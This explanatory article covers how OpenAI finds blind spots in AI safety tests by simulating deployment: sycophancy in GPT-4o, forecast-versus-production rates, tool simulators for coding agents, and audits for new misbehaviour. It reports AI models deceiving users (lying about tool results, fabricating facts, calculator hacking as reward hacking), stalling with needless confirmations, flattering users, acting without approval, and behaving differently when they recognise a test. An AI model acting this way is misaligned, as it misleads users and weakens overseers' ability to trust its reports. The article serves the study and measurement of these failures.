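# Finding blind spots in AI safety tests by simulating deployment before release

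## What is a blind spot in a safety test suite?

A blind spot in a safety test suite is a behaviour that occurs in real use but that the suite does not measure, or measures wrongly. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each new model for safety before they release it. They do much of this testing with a test suite, a fixed set of tests that give the model prepared inputs and record how often it misbehaves. Developers write most of these tests around failures they have already seen, so a model can pass the suite and still misbehave once the public starts using it.

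Since 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has also used deployment simulation to look for blind spots. It gives real past conversations to the candidate model, the one it is considering for release, and has the model respond. Most of the public evidence on the subject comes from OpenAI's own reports, which outsiders cannot check against the private conversations behind them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

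On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded from early usage that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

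OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

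Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of messages with no live user involved, "generally looked good". So did an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model reported that it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly in their testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying the related problem of emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include a test for either problem.

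OpenAI therefore had good results but a few uneasy testers, and it relied on the results. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the company published no scores with it, so outsiders can't judge how good the results were.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence alone, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The sycophancy test appeared three months later in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, a fall of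 about 64%. In early trials with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two measurements use different scales, but both fell, which is some evidence that a test, once written, can track real behaviour.

### What a suite contains and what it is for

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the usual test suite as a mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts produced by a language model or a script, and prompts from real conversations that testers picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial.

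OpenAI's system cards contain examples of most of these. In a test for bias, a user gives their name as Brian or Ashley and then asks for something like a fairy tale, and the testers check whether the replies differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. In a test for deception, the model has to answer questions with a web browser that does not work. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 replied deceptively 61% of the time in this test, and gpt-5-thinking did so 11% of the time. Other tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

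Red-teaming is more open-ended. People, or models acting as attackers, look for any weakness they can find in the candidate model, and the attacks that work often become fixed tests. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced an older jailbreak test with a harder one derived from red-teaming (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). The suite has also expanded as the product has changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers replies to users under 18, requests that combine text and images, tasks in which the model takes actions through other software, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email.

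A developer may run a safety test without letting the result block a release. In the spring of 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. If a developer measures a failure and releases the model anyway, the failure is not a blind spot, because the developer chose to accept it.

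Williams and colleagues distinguish two purposes that test suites serve at once. The first is stress-testing, which means finding out what the model does in situations that hardly ever arise but would be serious if they did, such as a request for help with a violent attack. Testers should choose the hardest cases available for this, because even a rare failure matters. The second is predicting what the model will do in ordinary use, including which new misbehaviours will appear and how often. Prompts chosen for stress-testing are poorly suited to prediction, just as a crash test shows how a car holds up in a collision but doesn't measure how often drivers will have one. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its plain-language summary of the research, OpenAI still calls traditional tests crucial for stress-testing but doubts their use as forecasts.

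### How developers describe ordinary use

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT when a museum opens, then asks it to check the museum's website for holiday closures. This exchange is part of production traffic, the real conversations between users and a released model. Cutting it off right after the user's second message leaves a prefix, which is a conversation up to and including a user message. Any model can write the next reply, including one that hasn't been released.

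A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or working text, before its answer. In the museum example, it might write there that the website failed to load and that the usual hours are a fair guess. If its reply then begins "According to the museum's website", the model has invented a source, and someone who read only the reply couldn't tell.

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of such replies, so developers use graders, which are language models with fixed instructions. The grader in this case labels whether a reply misstates or makes up what a tool returned. Williams and colleagues ran graders for 20 tracked categories of misbehaviour, ranging from disallowed sexual content to telling users that work is going on in the background when it isn't. For the categories that involve deception, the grader also reads the chain of thought.

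Graders make mistakes, so any rate measured with one is an estimate. When OpenAI had people check the grader it used for factual errors in GPT-5's replies, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did, which is reassuring if true.

Developers publish such results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The GPT-5 card, for example, has sections on disallowed content, sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception.

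### Challenging Prompts

OpenAI's recent system cards repeatedly use a test set now usually called Challenging Prompts (originally Production Benchmarks), and later comparisons rely heavily on it. It replaced the Standard evaluation, which asked models for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. By August 2025 recent models handled the Standard evaluation almost perfectly, so it could no longer show whether a new model was better or worse than the last. Challenging Prompts consists of conversations modelled on or taken from production traffic, in several languages and often with many turns. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. The model being tested replies to each conversation, and a grader decides whether the reply breaks the relevant policy.

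Selecting test cases from past failures keeps the test hard, but it also means that the failure rate describes known problem cases. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra cards include the same warning.

Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking show how large the difference can be. The last column divides the rate on the test by the rate in real use.

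| Category | Challenging Prompts failed | Violations per 100,000 real replies | Test rate ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 146 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on roughly one in 15 test prompts and one in 900 real replies. The test rate is higher, as expected, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. But no single factor converts test rates to real rates, because the test rate is about 61 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,230 times for graphic violence. As a result, graphic violence was more common than sexual content in the test, while sexual content was eight times as common in real use. The model failed none of the test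 prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, but still helped users with it in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

The real rates are also limited because they come from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic, which excludes business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### Three kinds of blind spot

A suite can miss a behaviour because it contains no test for it, as happened with sycophancy in April 2025. This kind of gap is hard to notice because it produces no bad score. Emotional reliance, where a model encourages a user's unhealthy dependence on it, was in a similar position for a while. In August 2025 OpenAI described emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare, and had no benchmark ready to publish. It announced a new set of test conversations on the subject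 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covered an update launched that October.

In other cases the test exists but gives the wrong result. It may get the failure rate wrong, as in the table above, or the direction of change, which is worse for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is an improvement. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the Challenging Prompts for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but Williams and colleagues found that the rate in production rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Tests can also give false alarms, as when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 and failures on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the production rate fell by almost half.

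Not every mismatch between a test and live use is a blind spot. GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse on the emotional-reliance test, but experiments with live users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate. The decline in the test score was not statistically significant, so it may have been noise rather than a real disagreement between the test and the experiments.

The remaining kind of blind spot arises when a test covers the right behaviour but under conditions unlike real use. Long conversations are the best-documented example. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation goes on. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.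 A test that sends only the first message and grades the reply would miss this failure.

OpenAI's remedy was a test in which a second model plays the user. The conversation depends on what the candidate model writes, and the grader checks every reply, whereas the older tests graded only the last one. OpenAI used these tests on GPT-5.4 for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, reasoning that some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. The tests resemble real use in length, but they don't measure how often ordinary people encounter these failures, because the simulated users are deliberately adversarial.

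These kinds of blind spot overlap, since unrealistic conditions are one reason a test reports the wrong rate, but they need different fixes. If a score is misleading, the developer can choose more representative prompts or interpret the score differently. If the setting is wrong, the developer can rebuild it. Comparing the test with real use will reveal either problem. When a behaviour has no test, there is no result to compare with real use, so somebody has to notice the behaviour before anyone can measure it.

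## How is a deployment simulated before release?

A deployment simulation starts from real conversations, so testers don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble. Williams and colleagues described a five-step procedure in June 2026: sample conversation prefixes, resample the replies, audit them for new misbehaviours, estimate how often each known misbehaviour will occur, and repeat the measurement after release.

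### One conversation through the five steps

Suppose the earlier museum conversation happened in January 2026 with GPT-5.2, and the candidate model is GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 answered the question about opening hours. When the user asked it to check the website for holiday closures, it replied that the site would not load and suggested phoning. The user then asked which bus to take.

OpenAI starts by drawing user messages at random from the recent traffic of the product it wants to simulate. Every eligible message has the same chance of being drawn, regardless of its content. The museum conversation has three user messages, so it could supply three different prefixes, while a conversation with thirty would have ten times as many chances. If OpenAI draws the message about holiday closures, the prefix ends with that message, and OpenAI drops GPT-5.2's reply and the question about the bus.

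A uniform draw keeps the proportions of ordinary use, unlike the selection behind Challenging Prompts. If one in a thousand messages asks for a birthday poem, about one in a thousand sampled prefixes will too. The share of bad replies in the sample therefore directly estimates the share in real use.

In the second step, GPT-5.4 reads the prefix and writes its own reply, in an environment OpenAI has made as much like production as it can. The earlier turns don't change, so GPT-5.4 continues from an answer about opening hours that GPT-5.2 wrote. Suppose GPT-5.4 can't load the website either, notes this in its chain of thought, and then tells the user that the website lists no closures.

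The simulation ends with that one reply, since nobody knows what the user would have said next. Because a prefix can be long, the simulation can still test replies late in long conversations, where OpenAI has found its safeguards to be less reliable. But it can't reveal failures that develop over several of the candidate model's own replies, because another model wrote all the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, though OpenAI still thinks it might make the simulation more faithful.

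Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track, and OpenAI adds any of interest to its list. The museum reply would add nothing to the list, because invented tool results already fall under a category called Lying About Tools.

The fourth step is to freeze the graders and count the flagged replies. Each grader is GPT-5 Thinking, run at high reasoning effort with a prompt that describes one misbehaviour. If OpenAI reworded a prompt between the forecast and the later check, a difference between the two rates might come from the wording rather than the model. The graders label only the last reply, so GPT-5.2's earlier mistakes don't count against GPT-5.4. The museum reply would get a flag for Lying About Tools and might also get one for Fabricated Facts, which covers information that the model presents as true although its chain of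 thought indicates otherwise.

Williams and colleagues forecast the rate for each category as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the total number sampled. This correction, known as Jeffreys smoothing, hardly changes the simple proportion K/N when K is large. With no flagged replies in 200,000, however, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. A nonzero forecast is sensible because a clean sample doesn't prove that a behaviour never happens, and it also lets them express errors as ratios without dividing by zero.

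For Lying About Tools, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198 per 100,000 replies, about three times GPT-5.2's real rate of 65. A sample of 200,000 would contain roughly 400 flagged replies, including the museum reply. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of the same size, so chance affects it much more.

These rates describe what the model writes, but ChatGPT has other safeguards that can stop a bad reply from reaching users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect fewer violations in live use than the simulation suggests.

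If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations with it. For GPT-5.4, the measurement covered days seven to 21 after release. The conversations come from whoever is using GPT-5.4 by then, so the original museum user has no part in this step. The real rate for Lying About Tools was 207 per 100,000, making this one of the closest of the 20 forecasts. Besides comparing the rates, Williams and colleagues check whether each one moved in the predicted direction and whether any important misbehaviour missing from the list appeared.

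### How closely OpenAI has followed the procedure

A forecast can inform a release decision only if it is made before the release. OpenAI registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the results. The main published comparison uses these later forecasts. Registering them before seeing the results protects against tuning them to fit, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

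OpenAI also could not carry out the last step fairly for GPT-5.5. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed its pipeline too much to compare GPT-5.5's production rates with the estimates it had published before release. It promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards. This gap matters because the check after release lets developers verify the method's results instead of taking them on trust.

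In April 2026, OpenAI called its deployment simulation pipeline experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, it considered the pipeline more thoroughly validated and had changed how it reported the results. However, it was still extending the technique and ran it on only one of the three GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol.

Simulation is appealing partly because it takes less repeated work than writing tests by hand. For each new handwritten test, somebody has to think of the failure and write prompts for it. A simulation needs a pipeline, which OpenAI describes as a one-time expense. After that, the company can look for rarer problems by running more conversations, and it can reuse the prefixes and graders for the next model.

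### Reading X → Y

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is 5.4 → 5.2, because GPT-5.4 writes the replies and the conversations come from GPT-5.2's deployment. The arrow does not show the order of release.

In symbols, D_Y is the distribution of prefixes in Y's deployment. OpenAI draws a prefix h from D_Y and has X write the next reply. For a category c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of those replies that show the misbehaviour, and r_c(X) is the share once X is in real use. The forecast treats the first as an estimate of the second:

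r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

This method relies on the assumptions that people will bring X roughly the same conversations they brought Y, and that X will behave in the simulated environment as it would in the real product. Either assumption could fail. For instance, users might give a more capable model harder work, or a simulated web search might return different pages from a real one.

After release, OpenAI can test the assumptions separately. In a 5.4 → 5.4 run, GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own deployment, so a gap between this run and the production rate points to the environment rather than the conversations. Comparing this run with 5.4 → 5.2, which uses the same model and environment, isolates the effect of the conversations.

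To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, OpenAI simulated both models on traffic from GPT-5.5's deployment and compared the results, rather than using GPT-5.5's production rates as the baseline. If the simulated environment makes some misbehaviour look too rare, it should do so for both models, and the comparison may still be sound. This works only as far as the environment affects both models alike, and it doesn't correct the predicted rates themselves. The system card gives both the predicted changes and the predicted rates. For example, it estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy.

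### Whose conversations, and what the graders look for

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of Thinking models, the versions that write a chain of thought.

| Deployment | Dates of the conversations | Number of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
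| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The sample size limits how rare a misbehaviour the method can measure. A misbehaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies will appear about once in a sample of 200,000, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer. The team drew prefixes from long stretches of each deployment to get a broad mix, but later suspected that the most recent weeks would have given better forecasts.

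The researchers excluded conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data. They also excluded Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that people don't want to keep, and traffic from OpenAI employees and from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. They left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. They excluded conversations with file attachments because the pipeline could not process them. For GPT-5.6, they also excluded multimodal conversations, such as those with images.

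The remaining conversations are mostly text chats by individual users. The simulation can't catch, for example, a model's tendency to invent clauses when summarising an uploaded contract. People who opt out or choose a temporary chat may also discuss different and more sensitive topics than other users, though the published figures can't confirm this.

Before running the simulation, OpenAI automatically removes account-linked identifiers and other identifying information, and it publishes only aggregate results. Removing this information protects users but can distort measurements. When GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in the simulation, OpenAI suspected that the removal had caused false positives and had affected the two models differently. It didn't explain how, but one possibility is that a reply looks made up when the name or address it relied on has been removed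 from the conversation.

The graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content or help that OpenAI's policies forbid:

- Harassment, hate and extremism. The hate category covers attacks on protected groups, and extremism includes propaganda and recruitment as well as practical help.
- Sexual content, with a separate category for sexual content involving minors, and graphic violence.
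- Help with wrongdoing, which OpenAI divides into violent and non-violent, and unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide.
- Replies that reinforce a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and replies that encourage harmful dependence on the model.

The other nine concern the model's own conduct, and most are forms of dishonesty. A model may say it is working in the background when it isn't, claim to have finished a task it hasn't done, or misreport what its tools returned. In calculator hacking, it uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Other categories cover fabricated facts, uncertain information that the model presents as certain, and claims of first-hand physical experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant.

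In confirmation hacking, the model stalls by asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. The last category, evaluation awareness, covers cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it is in a test. Unlike the other categories, this does no harm in itself. OpenAI tracks it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, which would make the other rates less trustworthy.

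Challenging Prompts, the test set OpenAI uses most consistently to compare models, has matching categories for nine of the eleven types of forbidden content but for none of the categories about conduct. It therefore doesn't cover the four most common misbehaviours in GPT-5.4's real traffic, which were all matters of conduct. Per 100,000 replies, Williams and colleagues found 322 cases of fabricated facts, 259 of misrepresented work, 247 of concealed uncertainty and 207 of lying about tools, compared with 110 of sexual content, the most common type of forbidden content. OpenAI does have other tests for deception.

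### Agents that use tools

In an ordinary chat, the prefix contains most of what the model needs, but Codex works on things outside the conversation. If asked why a nightly report has stopped arriving, it might open files, run programs, search logs and query other services. Such a task can involve hundreds of tool calls. Each result depends on what the files contained that day or whether a server was running, and sometimes on what Codex had changed earlier.

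To replay the task exactly, OpenAI would have to rebuild all of this, which is often infeasible. Connecting the candidate model to the live systems instead would risk causing the harms that OpenAI wants to forecast, because a model that tends to delete data or leak passwords could do so for real during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore use a tool simulator. When the candidate model issues a command, another language model writes the response that the tool would probably have given, and the candidate continues from there. Earlier researchers had also used language models to stand in for tools. The OpenAI team added four aids that make the responses more realistic:

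- The original trajectory, which is the record of what the earlier model did and what its tools returned. If the candidate opens the same log file, the simulator can return the same contents, and if it issues a similar command, the simulator can work out a plausible result. The record also preserves accidents, such as a service that briefly went down. These are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
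- The code as it stood at the time, in a container, a sealed-off environment where programs can run without affecting anything else. It includes files that the programmer had not yet added to version control. The simulator can run many commands there and return the actual output, as long as they don't need the network or anything else outside the container.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's responses usually look like.
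- Read-only connections to network services. The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, but it can't change anything.

Suppose the candidate model attributes the report's failure to full storage and tries to delete old backups without asking the user. The simulator can reply that the deletion succeeded. OpenAI then has a record of what the model did, and no backups have been deleted.

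The original trajectory helps less when the candidate model takes a very different path. If the earlier model read the logs and the new one rewrites the whole reporting program, the record will contain few matching calls, and the simulator has to rely on the other aids or invent responses. This is a problem because developers could learn the most from cases where the new model behaves least like the old one.

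### How realistic is the tool simulator?

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI's own employees. They chose internal use partly because a model can do damage inside the company before any public release, and partly because coding agents are an especially hard case. They sampled uniformly, but only from tasks for which they could recover the full state of the code, so the test provides little evidence about other tasks.

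In each trial, a judge model based on GPT-5.4 received a prefix and two continuations in random order, and had to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 produced the real continuation with real tools, and GPT-5.5 produced the other with simulated tools. The judge picked the simulated run in 11.6% of trials without the four aids and in 49.5% with all of them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick it 50% of the time, so 49.5% is about as high as the rate needs to be. Each aid that the team tested on its own appeared to help, and the benefits appeared to add up.

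The researchers also tried to keep the judge from being too easy to fool. Over eight rounds, they used AI agents to improve the simulator's and the judge's instructions in turn. But GPT-5.4 was the judge and also powered the simulator. A model may fail to detect oddities that it produces, and an experienced programmer might notice things that GPT-5.4 misses. On the other hand, different models wrote the two runs, so the judge could have used differences in style as clues even if every simulated response had been perfect. The result is useful, but it shows only that one capable model could not reliably spot the simulation, not that the simulation is realistic.

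OpenAI has reported similar tests with three of its system cards:

| Published | Model in the simulated run | Judge | Aids mentioned | Simulated run mistaken for the real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | code, original trajectory | about 47.5% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | based on GPT-5.4 | none | 11.6% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | based on GPT-5.4 | all four | 49.5% |
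| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | all four | 42% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | reconstructed workspace | 42.6% |

The April figure comes from OpenAI's statement that the judge picked the original run 52.5% of the time. The table can't establish whether the simulator got worse over the summer, because the judge, the model in the simulated run and the traffic all changed. From July the judge was a newer model, which may be better at spotting simulated runs. For GPT-5.5, the prefixes came from a mixture of internal use of GPT-5.4 Thinking and of an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a similar mixture, one generation later, for GPT-5.6 Sol. To find out whether the simulator had improved, OpenAI would have to give the old and new versions the same tasks and the same judge.

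A more direct check is to compare how often the model misbehaves in simulation and in real use, since a simulation could contain small giveaways without changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its internal Codex traffic and compared the results with what the model had done in that traffic. The difference between the rates of misaligned behaviour was just within the margin of error.

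By September 2026, simulating internal coding work had become a prominent part of OpenAI's case for a new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks (54,218 in the full system card) as evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used past tasks that included at least one tool call and whose conversation and workspace it could recover. Both models continued from the same prefixes, using the same software that connects Codex to its tools in production.

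A monitor then labelled each run with a type of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and neither model reached it. These labels are separate from the 20 categories for ChatGPT. The results mainly concern risk inside OpenAI, where employees use the models differently from the public.

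The Astra run also gave some reason to doubt the simulation's realism. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gave more weight to the judge's 42.6%, because several different models had produced the original traffic. It also found that metagaming, its term for reasoning about how one will be graded or monitored, was almost equally common in simulated and real use. Because Astra did not produce the original runs, its higher rate could mean either that it noticed something artificial about the simulation or that it mentions tests more often than earlier models.

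## How can an audit find misbehaviour that no test was written for?

Each of the 20 graders in OpenAI's main study checks for a misbehaviour that somebody has already described. If a candidate model misbehaves in a way that none of them covers, its replies can pass all 20. Finding that behaviour requires a search that doesn't start from a list of known misbehaviours.

A deployment simulation takes its situations from real users, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, whether it reveals a new behaviour depends on how many replies the developer simulates and how well the audit recognises misbehaviour in them. More computing power lets the developer simulate more replies but does less to improve recognition, and there is also less evidence about how well audits recognise misbehaviour.

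### Auditing replies without a list

Williams and colleagues give few details of the automated pipeline that audits the simulated replies. But they also audited GPT-5.4's real traffic after release, and their registered plan for that audit shows how a behaviour the pipeline proposes becomes a category.

An independent adjudication step first compares the proposed behaviour with the existing categories, using a rubric that the team fixed in advance. If the behaviour fits a known category, it doesn't count as new. If it fits none and passes adjudication, the team writes a grader for it, runs the grader over the whole sample and counts the cases.

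The decision about whether a misbehaviour is new matters because the boundaries between categories are often unclear. Suppose a model answers a question about a recipe but holds back the oven temperature, so the user has to write again. The reply stalls, as in the confirmation hacking that OpenAI already tracks, but it doesn't ask the user to confirm anything. It therefore counts as a new misbehaviour only if confirmation hacking is defined narrowly. A developer has some reason to prefer a broad definition, since a new type found after release means its list was incomplete. Setting the rubric beforehand, and separating this decision from the search, leaves less room for that preference to affect the result.

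So far OpenAI has searched only for new misaligned behaviours, but the same simulated replies could reveal other changes in a model, such as longer answers.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI credits this kind of audit with finding one new misbehaviour, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did arithmetic with the browser tool and presented the arithmetic as a web search.

Suppose a user earning 41,200 a year asks what a 3.9% pay rise would bring. The model enters the calculation into its browser tool, gets 42,806.80, and presents the figure as something it looked up. The figure is right, so a check for factual errors would find nothing wrong. But the user now wrongly believes that the model consulted a source. Williams and colleagues class this behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what its developers wanted to encourage.

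OpenAI's overall figures did show that GPT-5.1 had a problem with honesty. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reports that monitors reading the chain of thought judged GPT-5.1 Thinking to be deceptive in 7.7% of production traffic and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 1.6%. These totals combine lies about tools, fabricated facts, overconfidence, reward hacking, false claims of background work and other behaviour. A developer can see from such a total that something has gone wrong, but somebody still has to read the replies to find out what it is.

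OpenAI described calculator hacking in research it published after GPT-5.1's release. By March 2026, the company was tracking the behaviour before launches. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it among the deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", along with asking for unnecessary confirmation, which GPT-5.1 had also done.

Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on GPT-5.1's simulated deployment and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The behaviour was new with GPT-5.1, so reading the previous model's conversations couldn't have revealed it. It appeared only when GPT-5.1 answered the users' old questions.

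The audit was retrospective. OpenAI's plain-language summary says in one place that the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour and in another that the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release", but the paper supports the first wording. This matters because the researchers already knew that GPT-5.1 had a new misbehaviour and what it looked like. Even if nobody adjusted the pipeline to find it, they knew which of the audit's proposals to take seriously. A team auditing an unreleased model has to pick the real problems out of whatever the audit proposes, and the paper doesn't report how many false leads this audit produced.

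Calculator hacking was also easy to find, because its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured across the models in its study. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" of the audit's sensitivity, since it rests on one fairly common behaviour. As of their June 2026 paper it was the only positive case, and a developer can't estimate from one success what share of new behaviours an audit would miss.

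### How common does a new behaviour have to be?

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. This could mean that there was none to find or that the sample was too small to show it. Williams and colleagues therefore worked out how common a new behaviour would have to be for the audit to be very likely to catch it.

They assumed that the audit would need at least 10 occurrences in the sample to establish a new type of misbehaviour. A behaviour that occurs at a rate θ will appear Nθ times on average in a sample of N replies, but the actual number varies by chance. If the expected number is 10, the sample will contain fewer than 10 almost half the time, so the expected number has to be well above 10 to make 10 occurrences likely.

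How far above depends on the risk of a miss that the researchers will accept. They allowed a 5% chance of missing anything and assumed that there would be at most 10 new types. Sharing the 5% equally gives each type

0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005,

or half a percent. The threshold is then the smallest rate θ for which

Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.005.

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of occurrences in 700,000 independent draws. For a rare behaviour and a large sample, the Poisson distribution is a very close approximation and easier to calculate. If λ = Nθ is the expected number of occurrences, the probability of seeing fewer than 10 is the sum of e^(−λ) λ^k / k! for k from 0 to 9. Trying a few values of λ shows where the threshold falls:

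| Expected occurrences in 700,000 replies | Rate per 100,000 replies | Chance of fewer than 10 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 45.8% |
| 15 | 2.14 | 7.0% |
| 20 | 2.86 | 0.5% |

An expected count of 20 just meets the requirement. In 700,000 replies, that is a rate of about 2.86 per 100,000, or one reply in 35,000. If there were 10 new types of misbehaviour, each occurring at exactly this rate, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%, even if the types tend to occur together.

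The assumption of at most 10 types is somewhat arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend on it much. With only one possible type, the threshold would be about 2.2 per 100,000, and with 100 it would be about 3.4. The sample size matters far more, because halving it doubles the threshold.

In GPT-5.4's real traffic, 19 of the 20 categories of misbehaviour that OpenAI already tracks occurred at rates above the threshold of 2.86 per 100,000. The exception was evaluation awareness, at 2.2. If any of the 19 had been unknown, a sample of this size would very probably have contained enough cases to reveal it. But a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies, and the calculation doesn't account for how much harm each case does.

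This result also comes from real conversations after GPT-5.4's release, so it checks whether OpenAI's list was complete once people were already using the model. An audit before release has to rely on simulated replies, and OpenAI drew its earlier samples from about 200,000 conversations per deployment. With 200,000 replies, the same calculation gives a threshold of 20 ÷ 200,000, or 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 tracked categories occurred less often than that in GPT-5.4's traffic:

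- false claims of background work (8.3 per 100,000)
- replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs (5.2)
- extremism (4.6)
- unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide (3.7)
- evaluation awareness (2.2)

Three of these are among the most serious on the list.

The behaviour also has to show up in the simulation about as often as it will in real use. Calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, but the simulation had forecast only 1.7, or about three cases in a sample of 200,000. If the behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.4, the audit before release would have had far fewer than 10 cases to work with and could easily have missed it, even though its real rate was well above the threshold.

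### Would a monitor recognise something new?

The threshold calculation accounts only for sample size. Williams and colleagues assume that if a new type of misbehaviour occurs at least 10 times, the audit will always find it and the adjudication will always approve it. If that assumption is wrong, the absence of new types in GPT-5.4's traffic is weaker evidence than the threshold suggests.

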